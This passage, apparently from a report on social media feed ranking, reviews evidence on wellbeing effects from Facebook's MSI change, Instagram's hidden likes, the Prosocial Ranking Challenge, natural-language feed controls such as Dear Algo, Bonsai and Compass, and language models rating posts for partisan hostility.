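The third option is to set a limit on how far wellbeing may fall while the platform pursues other goals. A common mistake is to approve any change that causes no statistically significant fall. Suppose the limit is 0.02 standard deviations and the platform surveys 5,000 people in each group. If it finds no difference, the 95% confidence interval still runs from about −0.04 to +0.04, so the true fall could be twice the limit. Under this rule, a smaller survey makes a harmful change easier to approve. A safer rule is to approve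 a change only if the whole interval stays above −0.02, which takes about 39,000 answers per group. The platform also needs a long-term holdout, because ten changes that each reduce wellbeing by 0.015 could all pass and together reduce it by 0.15.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook made "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, an objective of its feed. Ginsberg and Burke (2017), who worked in research at the company, had already written that Facebook had changed the feed to encourage meaningful interactions and reduce passive consumption of low-quality content, even if some engagement measures fell in the short term.

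Facebook measured these interactions by counting actions. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a working paper by Harvard researchers based on leaked documents, lists MSI scores for likes, reactions and comments. Ranking for MSI roughly means applying the weighted sum from the first section to predictions of these actions. The target was therefore still a form of engagement, and a quarrel could score as highly as a conversation between friends. In 2021, Facebook stopped raising political posts based on predicted comments and shares, according to a document cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

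The measured effects on users were small. In a 2018 comparison with a holdout group, the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5%, or five more for every 1,000 who would otherwise have given it. Other large surveys found barely significant effects or none on whether people were satisfied with their feed, found it relevant or thought it showed them the people who mattered to them.

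Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare the new ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general wellbeing. This null result is more informative than most because the survey would probably have detected an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations if the two groups were equal in size, or about 0.03 if only a tenth of respondents were in the holdout. But the holdout group's friends were mostly on the new ranking. If those friends commented more on everyone's posts, people in the holdout received some of the effect too, and the comparison would have missed that part.

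### Hidden like counts

Instagram tried a narrower change, Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on other people's posts but let users see the counts on their own. Many teenagers had said they worried about getting too few likes. The project changed how the app displayed posts rather than how it ranked them, but it is an example of a platform targeting one specific cause of distress.

Instagram gave the prototype to 12% of its monthly users for six weeks in November and December 2019. It also surveyed about 2,700 younger users in each group. These are their average answers at week seven, on a five-point scale:

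| Question | Likes visible | Likes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How much did you care about the number of likes you got? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |

People with hidden like counts compared likes less but didn't report feeling better. Among older users, those with hidden counts felt slightly worse at week three (3.34 compared with 3.41), though the gap had almost closed by week seven. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* says in its summary that the project improved teenagers' wellbeing. This is based mainly on a question about whether hiding likes would make Instagram better or worse for them, which measures their opinion of the feature. However, with groups this small, the survey would usually have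 missed a wellbeing effect smaller than about 0.08 standard deviations.

A separate Instagram analysis, based on a survey of about 100,000 people in nine countries in March and April 2020, found that hiding likes reduced negative social comparison by 2%. Cunningham and colleagues report that hiding likes had no effect on general wellbeing.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2023) interpreted the results differently in its lawsuit against Meta. It quoted internal research that treated less negative comparison as a form of wellbeing in itself, and a message describing Daisy as a rare change that could improve wellbeing for almost everyone. The two sides can largely agree on the data. Daisy improved wellbeing a little if less negative comparison counts as wellbeing, but it had no detectable effect on a general wellbeing survey.

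Instagram could measure the drop in usage from Daisy far more precisely than its benefits. Usage logs cover everyone in the test, so the company could detect a 0.09% fall in daily users, with a margin of error of 0.07 percentage points. A survey of a few thousand people can't detect a benefit anywhere near that small. A company that waits for statistically significant results will therefore tend to detect losses in usage before it detects benefits.

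Instagram launched hidden likes in May 2021 as an opt-in setting. As noted earlier, only 0.72% of users hid likes when the setting was off by default, while 35% kept them hidden when it was on by default. If the 2% reduction in negative comparison scaled with use, it would shrink to about 0.7% with likes hidden by default and 0.014% with the setting off by default. People who choose the setting may benefit more than average, but even a tenfold benefit would raise the latter figure to only about 0.14%.

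In August 2026, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a multistate settlement with Meta that, if a court approves it, would disable like counts on teenagers' own posts (*AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes*, 2026). The 2019 test is only a rough guide to the effects of this change, since it covered users of all ages and let them keep seeing the like counts on their own posts.

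### Effects on a few people and between people

A tiny average effect can hide serious harm. Suppose a new ranking shows more diet videos to the 2% of users who have an eating disorder, which lowers their wellbeing by half a standard deviation, and nobody else is affected. The average effect is −0.01 standard deviations, which takes 157,000 answers per group to detect. If the platform could survey only the people at risk, it would need about 63 answers per group.

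The platform rarely knows who these users are, and this kind of health information is sensitive. Checking dozens of groups after the test also produces false alarms, so the platform should decide beforehand which ones to examine. Workshop participants disagreed about how much differences between groups matter. Several platforms often saw large differences by country, age or amount of use, while others found that most ranking changes had similar proportional effects on most groups. A platform can also act on exposure instead of waiting for wellbeing results. One change to YouTube's recommendations aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it.

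Experiments that randomise individuals can also miss effects that spread between people. If one member of a group of friends gets a calmer feed, she still sees what the others write after reading the old one. Suppose the calmer feed raises her wellbeing by 0.01 standard deviations, and by another 0.03 if her friends have it too. An ordinary A/B test would measure 0.01, although launching the feed for everyone would produce 0.04. The missed effects can also be harmful, for example if a ranking that helps people find supportive groups also helps bullies find their targets.

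Platforms can assign whole clusters of friends to the same version, but people in a cluster tend to give similar answers, so each person's answer adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation between its members' answers. With clusters of 100 and a correlation of only 0.01, the sample must be about twice as large.

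### Independent tests

The effect of quitting social media is a rough guide to how much a new ranking might change wellbeing. Northeastern University describes an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook or Instagram before a US election. The improvement in their emotional wellbeing was 15% to 22% of that from an average psychological intervention, such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness. The benefits of leaving Facebook were larger for people over 35, undecided voters and those without college degrees. A new ranking could in principle do more good than quitting if it made the feed actively helpful, but most ranking changes alter people's lives much less than quitting does.

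*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* provides the largest independent test so far of how alternative feeds affect wellbeing. Its browser extension changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. Participants kept the platforms' own ranking or got one of five alternatives. They answered the WHO-5, a standard five-question survey about the past two weeks, with items such as how often they had felt calm or woken up rested. They also reported good and bad experiences on each platform, and how they felt about their own party and the opposing one.

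These are the effects in standard deviations, with asterisks marking those that were significant at the 5% level:

| Feed | Wellbeing | Experience on the platforms | Hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts | −0.006 | −0.025 | −0.015 |
| Raise constructive posts, lower toxic ones | +0.003 | −0.016 | −0.042* |
| Add posts that challenge political stereotypes | +0.013 | −0.064* | −0.020 |
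| Add political posts with appeal to both parties | −0.013 | −0.010 | −0.011 |
| Add reliable news | −0.016 | −0.068* | −0.044* |
| All five combined | −0.003 | −0.038* | −0.027* |

No feed had a detectable effect on wellbeing. For all five combined, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.03, so a large average effect is unlikely, but the experiment can't rule out one of 0.02. People were also asked in their feeds whether the platform was making them angry, sad or disgusted that day. Their answers showed no significant change either, though there were only 2,297 of them.

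The feed that added news reduced hostility between the parties the most, but it also made people's experience of the platforms worse. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about political opponents may be depressing, or that the feeds suffered because the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team had no proper cycle of user testing. A platform that aimed only to reduce hostility would have picked this feed, though a limit on bad experiences might have blocked it.

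The researchers did not design any of the feeds to improve wellbeing, and the extension worked only on desktop computers. Participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in the monitored browser, although just over half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day. The extension therefore left most of what many of them saw unchanged. Their friends and the people they followed were also still using the ordinary feeds.

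## Feeds that take instructions in ordinary language

A platform might learn from a wellbeing survey that people are unhappy with their feeds, but not that one of them is tired of celebrity gossip and wants to learn to build a PC. She can now tell the platform this in a sentence such as "more PC building, less celebrity gossip", which a language model can turn into changes to her feed. Until recently she had to use "not interested" buttons, lists of muted words or menus of topics. Software has to work out which posts she means, because her sentence is about posts she hasn't seen yet.

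### What the platforms offer

In February 2026, Meta introduced a feature on Threads, its text-based social network, that lets users say what they want in their feeds. It launched first in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand. The idea came from a meme in which users posted mock prayers to the recommendation algorithm, Small (2026) reports in *Threads Turns ‘Dear Algo’ Meme Into Official Feature*. A user writes "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what she wants more or less of, and her feed changes for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says that each request first needs approval and that the feed should update shortly afterwards, ideally within minutes. Posts that appear because of the request are labelled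 as such. Anyone who reposts a request applies it to their own feed too.

Because the requests are public, they are easy to copy but unsuitable for private matters. Someone who wants fewer posts about babies after a miscarriage may not want to say so publicly.

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lets people adjust topics. Bell (2026), in *You Can Personalize Your Instagram Algorithm Now*, reported that it reached the main feed in June 2026 but didn't let users ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Facebook's version followed on 13 October 2026. Its users can add topics in their own words, and after they tap "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked. Meta says recommendations respond within the same session.

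Other platforms offer different kinds of control:

| Platform | What users can do |
|---|---|
| TikTok | Adjust topics and filter out keywords |
| X | Tap "not interested"; Elon Musk has promised that people will be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok, X's chatbot |
| YouTube | Tap "not interested"; outside researchers have added written requests to YouTube Shorts with a browser extension |
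| Bluesky | Choose or build custom feeds, using tools from outside developers such as Skyfeed and Graze |

No company appears to have published how much weight its feed gives a user's instructions relative to her behaviour. Meta says Facebook combines people's text with "everything we already understand about what you enjoy", but gives no weights. Trattner (2026) points out in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* that TikTok says its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely. X has published its weight for "not interested", but that weight applies to a prediction that the user will tap the button, not to an instruction she has given.

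### Interpreting the request

Academic systems show in more detail how a written request becomes a feed. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that builds Bluesky feeds from written descriptions. It plans the feed, collects posts, scores them against the user's wishes and ranks them.

In the planning stage, the language model GPT-4o turns the description into suggested sources, a list of things to include and a list of things to limit. The user can edit both lists. She has to choose whether Bonsai should show celebrity gossip "less often" or "never", because her original sentence doesn't settle it. "Less" could also mean a month's break. The model also has to classify borderline cases that her sentence doesn't clearly cover, such as a video of a film star assembling a gaming PC.

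People rarely think of such cases in advance. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* tested whether an interview would help them. Its 400 American participants each wrote a description of a feed they would like. About half then answered questions from a language model about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. The others received written guidance on the same subjects and wrote a second description themselves. The software built a feed from each description, using a fixed collection of 20,000 Bluesky posts, and participants compared the top 20 posts from their two feeds:

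| How people made the second feed | Preferred the second | No preference | Preferred the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

With the interview, the share of posts people liked rose from 50% to 56%, and the share they disliked fell from 28% to 22%. One participant asked for sports news and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. The interviewer asked which leagues mattered, and the second feed covered American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts instead.

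Some people, though, found the feed too narrow after the interview and complained of repetition. The study measured reactions to 40 posts in one sitting, so it can't show whether people would still prefer the more specific feed after a month.

Software can also add detail that makes a request less accurate. *Compass*, the YouTube Shorts extension mentioned above (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026), expands each preference into a list of subtopics. In a test on 408 pairs of preferences and videos that users had labelled, it scored a relevant video above an irrelevant one about 90% of the time when it used the user's own short phrase, but 84% of the time when it used the expanded list. The researchers kept the expansion anyway because it gives users something they can read and correct.

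Other wishes are hard to put into words or uncomfortable to write down. One Bonsai user couldn't define a type of post they disliked, which promoted tools without quite being advertising. Another struggled to describe their sense of humour. A third wanted to see less about a political conflict, but felt it was wrong to write this down when the people living through it couldn't tune it out.

### Finding posts that match

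A system can reduce gossip in a feed by filtering it out, but it can only show more about PC building if it has found posts on the subject. Large platforms gather candidate posts partly from past behaviour, so someone who has watched gossip for a year may have few posts about PC building among her candidates. Reranking those candidates would push the gossip down but wouldn't add posts about PC building, so the system has to run a new search.

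Bonsai searches the sources the user approved during planning. It collects up to 100 posts from each, going back 96 hours, and looks for new ones every 30 minutes. It suggests sources from a database of 1,277 feeds, 300 lists and 205 "starter packs" (curated sets of accounts). One participant asked for people in their area and for accounts followed by people they already followed. Bonsai had neither kind of data but built a feed anyway. The participant found it overwhelming because everyone in it was a stranger.

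A detailed request can also fail because too few posts match it. In the interview study, a Star Wars fan got more relevant posts from the first description than from the detailed one. The collection had too few Star Wars posts to satisfy all the extra preferences, so the system filled the feed with posts that met some of those preferences but had nothing to do with Star Wars. The interviewer had no information about what was in the collection, so it could encourage people to ask for posts that weren't there.

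### Scoring the candidates

Bonsai's language model then gives every post a score from 0 to 10:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 8–10 | Strongly preferred |
| 5–7 | Preferred |
| 3–4 | Not covered by the instructions |
| 1–2 | Show less often |
| 0 | Never show; Bonsai removes the post |

With a single score, a post can rank highly even if it goes against one of the user's requests. When *Social Media Feed Elicitation* used one prompt to judge both topic and quality, posts on forbidden topics still got high scores if they met the other criteria. A witty, well-sourced piece of gossip might score well even if the user had asked for no gossip. The software was therefore changed to discard irrelevant posts first and then rate the quality of the rest.

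To check Bonsai's accuracy, seven people judged 60 posts each from 14 randomly chosen feeds. They rated 70% of the posts relevant or perfectly relevant and 16% irrelevant, and said that Bonsai should have excluded another 7% because the user had asked not to see such posts.

Running a large model on every post is also slow and expensive, and El Malki and colleagues think platforms are unlikely to adopt their design directly. People spend only a few seconds on each short video, so Compass uses a method that needs less computation. A small model describes each upcoming video from its title, tags and three still images. Compass then converts the description and the user's preference into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. If the similarity is close to the cutoff, Compass can ask the user whether the video fits.

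### Combining the request with other signals

A feed that followed the request alone might fill up with old or obscure posts about PCs. Bonsai therefore also ranks posts by recency and popularity, and the user chooses how much each should count. It measures popularity as likes plus three times reposts plus two times replies, then combines the three rankings with a weighted Borda count. In a simple version of this method, a post earns one point for every post it beats in each ranking, and the software multiplies those points by the weight of that ranking. Here is an invented example with three posts:

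| Post | Points for relevance | Points for recency | Points for popularity | Total with weights 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC building guide | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| News about graphics cards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Film star's gaming PC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

With the second set of weights, the film star comes first even though the instructions haven't changed. Bonsai doesn't use the user's own likes, but other people's engagement can still determine what she sees.

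A platform such as Facebook also has predictions about her own behaviour. It could, in principle, add the instruction to its value model as another term:

score = engagement score + (w × match with the instruction)

Suppose a gossip video has an engagement score of 0.9 and a match of −1, while a PC video has 0.5 and +1. The PC video ranks first only if the weight w is above 0.2. With w at 0.1, the gossip video scores 0.8 and the PC video 0.6, so the gossip video still ranks first. The user can't tell from her feed whether the platform misunderstood her request, found no suitable posts or gave the request too little weight.

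Combining instructions with behaviour also removes a freedom that Bonsai's users valued. One said they could like or reply to a post without worrying that this would change what they saw later. On a combined feed, people still have to be careful about what they like.

### Keeping the request up to date

Three days may be long enough to follow a basketball final or avoid spoilers for a television series, but not to learn to build a PC. Hayes told Technology Magazine that the period might change, and that engaging with many of the requested posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them. That could work for the PC videos. How it would work for requests to see less gossip is less clear, because a user who sees less of it has fewer chances to show that she doesn't want it.

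Bonsai keeps its instructions until the user edits them, so users have to update them themselves. El Malki and colleagues gave it to 15 Bluesky users, 14 of them academics, for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025. The participants built 36 feeds. Four people put in extra work and found it worthwhile, and five were satisfied after minimal edits. For the other six, the first feed fell short of expectations, and they either stopped using it or built another. The study had no comparison group, so it describes what using such a feed is like but can't show whether it is better than an ordinary one.

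Compass automates some of this work. If fewer than 6% of the videos in a user's feed over 48 hours match something she asked for, it searches YouTube for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab to influence the recommendations. If that doesn't work, it inserts matching videos directly into the feed. It also removes videos she wants to avoid, suggests new preferences based on what she does, and shows her summaries of what she has been watching.

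Barua and colleagues compared this with a simpler version, in which people had to open a separate page to change their preferences or adjust the feed again. Eight people used Compass and seven used the simpler version, in up to five half-hour sessions over ten days:

| Average per participant | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos that matched a "see more" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
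| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Rounds of simulated activity | 21.5 | 5.9 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Compass users also felt more in control, but their higher ratings for purposeful scrolling and time well spent could be due to chance. The two versions did not differ significantly on content that people wanted to avoid, which isn't surprising because both filtered it out.

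The researchers recruited a very small sample through personal connections and word of mouth, mostly among people aged 18 to 24, and paid each person $80. Participants agreed not to use YouTube on the same account outside the sessions, so their other activity interfered less with their instructions than it would in ordinary life. The method would be hard to use on a large scale because it sends YouTube likes for videos that nobody has watched.

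### Getting people to use controls

Controls help only the people who use them, and Cunningham and colleagues found that most controls reach only a few percent of users. Research from 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of the algorithmic feed. In surveys cited in internal Meta documents, young people said they felt overwhelmed by trying to change even their notification settings.

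Platforms have gotten more people to use controls by introducing them to the controls when they join, prompting them at certain points in a session, and placing the control on every post. One platform found that such measures could increase use as much as tenfold. But if only 0.5% of people used a control to begin with, 95% would still not be using it after a tenfold increase. Defaults affect far more people, as the test of hidden like counts showed.

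It isn't clear whether written requests will do better. Some workshop participants hoped that an AI assistant would attract people who want things the menus don't offer. Others doubted that users who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. Meta doesn't appear to have published how many people use Dear Algo or Your Algorithm, so there is no newer evidence on this from a large platform.

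The small studies suggest that where the control appears matters at least as much as whether it accepts ordinary language. Both versions of Compass let people state their preferences in their own words. With the simpler version, seven people made one refinement in total, and one person forgot the software existed. With the full version, people made 92 refinements, 73 of them directly in the feed. Facebook's follow-up questions also appear in the feed, so they have a better chance of being used than a settings page.

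### Learning from a few dislikes

A platform can also make more use of the feedback it already gets. In 2022 Facebook found that people used about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. Its p(dislike) model, which produced the dislike predictions described earlier, let feedback from a few people affect the feeds of many who had never dismissed a post.

Cunningham and colleagues give these results from an internal document:

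| Measure | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| "Worth your time" | +3.3% |
| "Helps to understand political issues" | +3.9% |
| "Leads to useful political discussions" | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" | −8% to −10% |

These effects are large compared with those in the ranking tests described earlier, although the workshop paper gives no margins of error. They suggest that a platform can improve its feed without persuading most people to use a control.

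A dislike model can be biased in the same way as a survey with few respondents, and it relies on past reactions. If a user decided this morning to build a PC, her earlier taps wouldn't show it, but she could tell the feed in one sentence.

### When behaviour contradicts the request

Suppose a user asks for less celebrity gossip, and a week later she watches a gossip video to the end. She may have given in to an impulse, changed her mind, or wanted to check whether a rumour was true. Trattner notes that watch time can't reliably distinguish such reasons.

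If the platform treats her request as just another signal, her behaviour can gradually cancel it. In a hypothetical system, the request lowers the score for gossip by 0.3, and each gossip video she finishes raises it by 0.1. After three videos, the request has no effect, though she hasn't withdrawn it and gets no notice that it has stopped working.

The platform could instead obey the request until she changes it, or ask her what she wants. To compare the three rules, imagine 100 people who asked for less gossip and then watched some to the end. Assume that 20% of them answer a follow-up question, that they answer honestly, and that the platform keeps the original request for everyone else:

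| Rule | Mistakes if 30 people have changed their minds | Mistakes if 70 have |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the request | 30 | 70 |
| Follow the behaviour | 70 | 30 |
| Ask, and otherwise keep the request | 24 | 56 |

The best rule depends on how many people have changed their minds, which no platform can tell from its logs. Asking people whether they have changed their minds always does better than keeping their request without asking, but the response rate limits the benefit. If the response rate were 2%, as in some of the surveys described earlier, asking 100 people would prevent about one mistake at most.

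If the app reminds users of their requests, keeping an outdated one is also an easier mistake to correct than dropping one they still want. A user can delete the outdated request, but she may not notice a dropped one until her feed is full of gossip again, and then she has to repeat it. This favours keeping requests, at least for a while. But a permanent ban on a topic would stop the platform from detecting a new interest in it.

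Trattner proposes that an explicit pause should last for its stated period unless the user changes it, while a softer "show less" could adapt to the user's behaviour as long as the app makes that clear. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors also recommend that feedback have quick and lasting effects. Trattner adds that controls should separate a subject from its source, so that users can see fewer disaster videos and still follow their local newspaper.

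A stated period, such as a month, would also give the platform a natural time to ask whether she wants to extend the pause. Until then, it could keep gossip out of her recommendations, however many gossip videos she finds for herself.

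## Language models as judges of content

Bonsai and Compass use language models to check whether a post fits what one user asked for. A platform could also write a single standard, have a model rate every post against it, and use the ratings in everyone's feed. It could then rank by qualities that user behaviour doesn't reveal, such as whether a post encourages contempt for political opponents. It wouldn't need to collect thousands of labelled examples to train a classifier.

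Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, developed an early version of this method. An objective function is the quantity a system tries to maximise or minimise, and a "societal" one is built from a concept that social scientists already know how to measure. They chose a scale of anti-democratic attitudes with eight parts:

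- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to mix with the other side
- biased judgement of politically charged facts.

### From a written idea to a score

The original scale measures people's attitudes, so Jia and colleagues had to adapt it to posts. They asked how far a post would promote each attitude in its readers, and wrote a rubric, a set of scoring rules, for rating this from 1 (not at all) to 3 (strongly). For "support for undemocratic practices", the rubric looks for three features:

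- A: the post supports an undemocratic practice
- B1: it calls the other party names
- B2: it is emotional or exaggerated.

A post gets a 1 if it has none of these, a 2 if it lacks A but has B1 or B2, and a 3 if it has all three. For dislike of the other party's supporters, only name-calling and emotion count. A post with one of them gets a 2, and a post with both gets a 3.

Suppose someone writes: "The Purple Party crooks are destroying our country! Our governor should ignore their judges." This post gets a 3 on both scales. Changing it shows how much depends on the rules:

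| Invented post | Support for undemocratic practices | Dislike of the other side |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 3 | 3 |
| "The Purple Party crooks have put up bus fares." | 2 | 2 |
| "Our governor should ignore the court's ruling." | No rule applies | 1 |

The complaint about bus fares gets a 2 for supporting undemocratic practices, although it supports none. The rubric has no rating for the third post, which calmly proposes defying a court.

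To check the model against people, two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts and agreed closely. They then turned the rubric into prompts for GPT-4, refined the wording on 205 of the posts and tested it on the other 200. Adding the eight ratings gives each post a total between 8 and 24. GPT-4's totals differed from the researchers' by 1.2 points on average, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.75.

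GPT-4's individual ratings were less impressive. They matched the researchers' ratings 81.5% of the time, but a program that always answered "1" would have matched about 79% of the time. On support for undemocratic practices, the researchers gave 99% of the test posts a 1. GPT-4 agreed with them on only 72.5% of the posts, so it must have rated more than a quarter of them higher than the researchers did. The rule that gives a 2 for name-calling alone may be part of the reason.

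The last step is reranking. Jia and colleagues put the posts with the lowest totals first. A platform would more likely subtract a penalty from each post's score in its value model. Suppose the quarrelsome post from the first section had a total of 14 and the useful guide had the minimum of 8. A penalty of 0.05 for each point above 8 would cut the quarrelsome post's score from 0.65 to 0.35, the same as the guide's.

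### Tests on a mock feed

In March 2023, Jia and colleagues tested the researchers' own ratings on 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans. Most participants read 60 political posts on a website that looked like a social media feed, while one group saw no feed. They then rated their feelings towards the other party. The table shows how much less hostile each group was than people whose feed put the most popular posts first, on a scale of 0 to 100:

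| Feed | Reduction in hostility |
|---|---|
| Anti-democratic posts ranked last | 5.0 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced with pro-democratic ones | 4.5 |
| Anti-democratic posts hidden behind warnings | 3.2 (not significant) |
| Newest posts first | 4.8 |
| Balanced between left and right | 1.0 (not significant) |
| No feed | 8.1 |

In a second experiment, with 558 people, ranking by the researchers' ratings reduced hostility by 5.9 points and ranking by GPT-4's reduced it by 5.5. The model could therefore replace human raters for this purpose.

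Neither experiment shows that the feed needed a judge. Chronological order worked about as well as ranking by the ratings, and reading nothing had the largest effect, although its advantage over the reranked feed could be due to chance. The comparison feed was also extreme, because it contained only political posts and ranked them by their total likes, comments, shares and other reactions rather than by predictions about each reader. In the first experiment, no feed significantly changed people's support for undemocratic practices. The warnings made people more likely to feel that the site threatened free speech, but ranking the same posts lower did not.

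### A field experiment on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the same idea on people's own feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* (2024). *Science* published the final version as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). The detailed figures here come from the 2024 version.

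The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign. Participants used X on a computer, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds had to concern politics or social issues. A browser extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked the political posts for the eight attitudes. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight.

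The study lasted ten days, and the feeds stayed unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension then moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random half of the participants. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the political views of those in the treatment group. The remaining participants in each experiment kept their ordinary feeds. People could still reach the posts that had moved down if they scrolled far enough. Jia, who also worked on this study, told Northeastern University that the team had avoided removing posts because of possible concerns about censorship.

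Moving hostile posts down cut people's exposure to them by 91%, while adding posts raised it by 23%. These are the effects on scales of 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the study | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
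| Anger while using the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

The two experiments changed people's feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which makes a chance result less likely. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The results did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

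The effects may not last. Those on anger and sadness were no longer significant by the end of the study. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the 2.1-point rise in warmth to about three years of change in American attitudes, but that comparison doesn't show how long the rise lasts. In-feed measurements may also exaggerate the benefit, because the questions appeared next to where a hostile post had been, and people with ordinary feeds had often just read that post.

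The experiment also can't show how much of the effect came from the model's judgement. Hostile posts made up about a third of the political posts participants saw, so moving them down reduced the amount of politics in the feed as well as the hostility. A third group, whose feeds lost the same number of calmer political posts, would have helped separate the two explanations.

### The effect on engagement

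The 2024 version reports no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts. But people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they viewed, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. If real, these differences would mean 16% fewer likes and 38% fewer reposts per post viewed. The study was therefore too small to rule out losses a platform would care about.

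The Decoder's article on the study reported that engagement fell slightly, with people who had calmer feeds spending less time on X and liking fewer posts. The number of likes can fall even if people like the same share of the posts they see, because they may view fewer posts. The researchers recorded both the number and the share. A small loss of engagement is therefore plausible, but its size is unclear, and neither account shows whether people would keep using X over several months.

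### Letting users weight their values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a system in which users choose what should count, whereas the X experiment applied the same standard to everyone in a group. GPT-4o rates each post from 0 to 6 on the 19 basic values used in the audit of X described earlier. Its prompt includes a definition of each value, two example posts that the researchers had rated, and the new post's text, images and links. Users then give each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies the ratings by the weights and adds up the results.

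Suppose GPT-4o rates a post about a cycling club's annual race 5 for tradition and 4 for achievement. For a user who sets a weight of 1 on tradition and −0.5 on achievement, the post scores 5 − 2 = 3. It scores 4 for a user who sets a weight of 1 on achievement and leaves tradition at 0.

The researchers checked the ratings against 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the people's average by 0.95 points, while a single person's rating differed from the average of the others by 1.07. People did slightly better than the model on three values: novelty, pleasure and achievement.

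Predicting a post's average rating better than an individual person does is a fairly low bar, because an average can hide disagreement. If two people rate a post 0 and two rate it 6, a model that predicts 3 matches the average exactly but matches none of the four ratings.

In the first experiment, 141 people compared two versions of their own X feed and tried to pick out the one ranked by a particular value. They succeeded 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves. They recognised their feed about 73% of the time if they had changed one value, and about 62% of the time if they had changed more.

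The 47 people who could adjust all 19 values mostly chose weights that fitted their personal values, with an average correlation of 0.39. Their feeds boosted values such as caring and equality much more than wealth and power, and novelty and independence more than tradition and security.

The order of posts in these feeds was almost unrelated to X's order. The average Kendall's tau was 0.06. Tau is the share of post pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the rankings therefore agreed on 53% of pairs on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

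The paper concludes that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The result supports a weaker claim, because a random shuffle would also have a tau near zero. X had already selected every post for the user's feed, so its selection could reflect the user's values even if the order didn't. The experiments also tested whether people could recognise their feeds, not whether they preferred them.

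### One standard or one user's view

A language model can answer several different questions about a post, and each needs its own test:

| Question | Does the rating depend on the user? | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| How much hostility does this post express? | No | Trained raters using the same rubric |
| How strongly does this post express tradition? | No, but each user chooses its weight | A varied group of raters |
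| Does this post fit what she asked for? | Yes | Her own judgement of the match |
| Would she say this post was worth her time? | Yes | Her survey answers |

A model that answers one question accurately could be useless for another. In the Twitter audit, many people wanted tweets that attacked the other side. A feed that used accurate predictions of their answers would rank those tweets higher, while one that used accurate hostility ratings would rank them lower.

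Even when users choose the weights, the model determines what counts as an example of each value. If it gave a post about a Christmas market a 5 for tradition and one about a Diwali festival a 3, a user who asked for more tradition would see the Christmas post first, even if she celebrates Diwali. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) presents the method tested on X as a possible way to give people more control over their feeds, but in the experiment the researchers chose both the standard and which participants' feeds it applied to.

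### Context, language and political slant

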